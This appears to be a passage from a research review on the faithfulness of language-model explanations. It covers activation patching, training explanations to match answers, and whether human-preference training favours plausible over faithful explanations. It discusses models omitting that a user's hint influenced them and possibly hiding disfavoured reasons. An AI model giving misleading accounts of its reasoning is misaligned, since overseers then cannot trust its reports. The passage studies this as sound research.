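Activation patching gave further evidence that the explanations depend on the same computation as the answers. Copying hidden representations between prompts shifted the answer and the explanation in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second part.

This training targets the ability to predict one's own answer to a different input, which DeepSeek-R1 seemed to lack. But Guo and colleagues told the model which cue to imagine removing. To find the smallest edit that changes its answer, a model would also have to search through many possible edits and predict the result of each.

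The choice of measure can limit what training achieves. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) generated five explanations for each answer and ranked the question's words by their influence on the answer and on each explanation. They trained two Llama models to prefer the explanation whose word ranking was closest to the answer's. On one set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation for the larger model rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Training it only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the improvement depended on the comparison with a worse explanation.

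The gains carried over to questions from other datasets, but they largely disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured influence with a different attribution method. They conclude that the methods capture different ideas of importance. The trained models also may not have learned to name the influential words, because a word in the question can influence an explanation without appearing in it.

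### Whether human approval favours plausible explanations

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between responses. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. If raters instead reward explanations that sound right, training should make explanations more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

The argument is right that approval does not directly reward faithfulness. A rater who sees only the version of the story in which Jordan "secretly" stayed late can't know that the model would have answered differently without that word. But that doesn't mean approval rewards unfaithfulness. When a model's real reasons are good, stating them is an easy way to sound convincing.

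The available evidence does not show a general decline in faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues examined successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training. Those stages include more than training on human preferences, so the study can't isolate the effect of preference training. Cheah and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McMillan and others in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in some settings.

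Plausibility and faithfulness can also change separately. When Admoni and colleagues trained models to make their explanations more consistent with their answers, three people's average plausibility rating fell only from 2.92 to 2.88 out of 3. Ratings were so close to the maximum before training that this small test could have detected a loss of plausibility but hardly any gain. The two did conflict when Kalyvas and colleagues prompted models to give reasons first, which made the edits look more human but work less often. However, this conflict came from the prompt, not from training on approval.

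The argument is most convincing when raters would dislike the real reason. Before training, the models that Cheah and colleagues tested seldom mentioned that a user's hint had influenced them, and GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures sounds better than a preference for saving women. But if models had generally learned to hide such reasons, their explanations should be especially misleading when a person's race or sex changes. In the income predictions that Mayne, Kang and colleagues studied, explanations were more likely to be misleading when education or occupation changed, while race and sex made little difference.

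Researchers could test the argument directly by training two copies of the same model, one with human preference data and one without, and giving both the insertion test. The most informative insertions would be ones a rater would consider a bad reason for an answer, such as a hint about what the user wants to hear.
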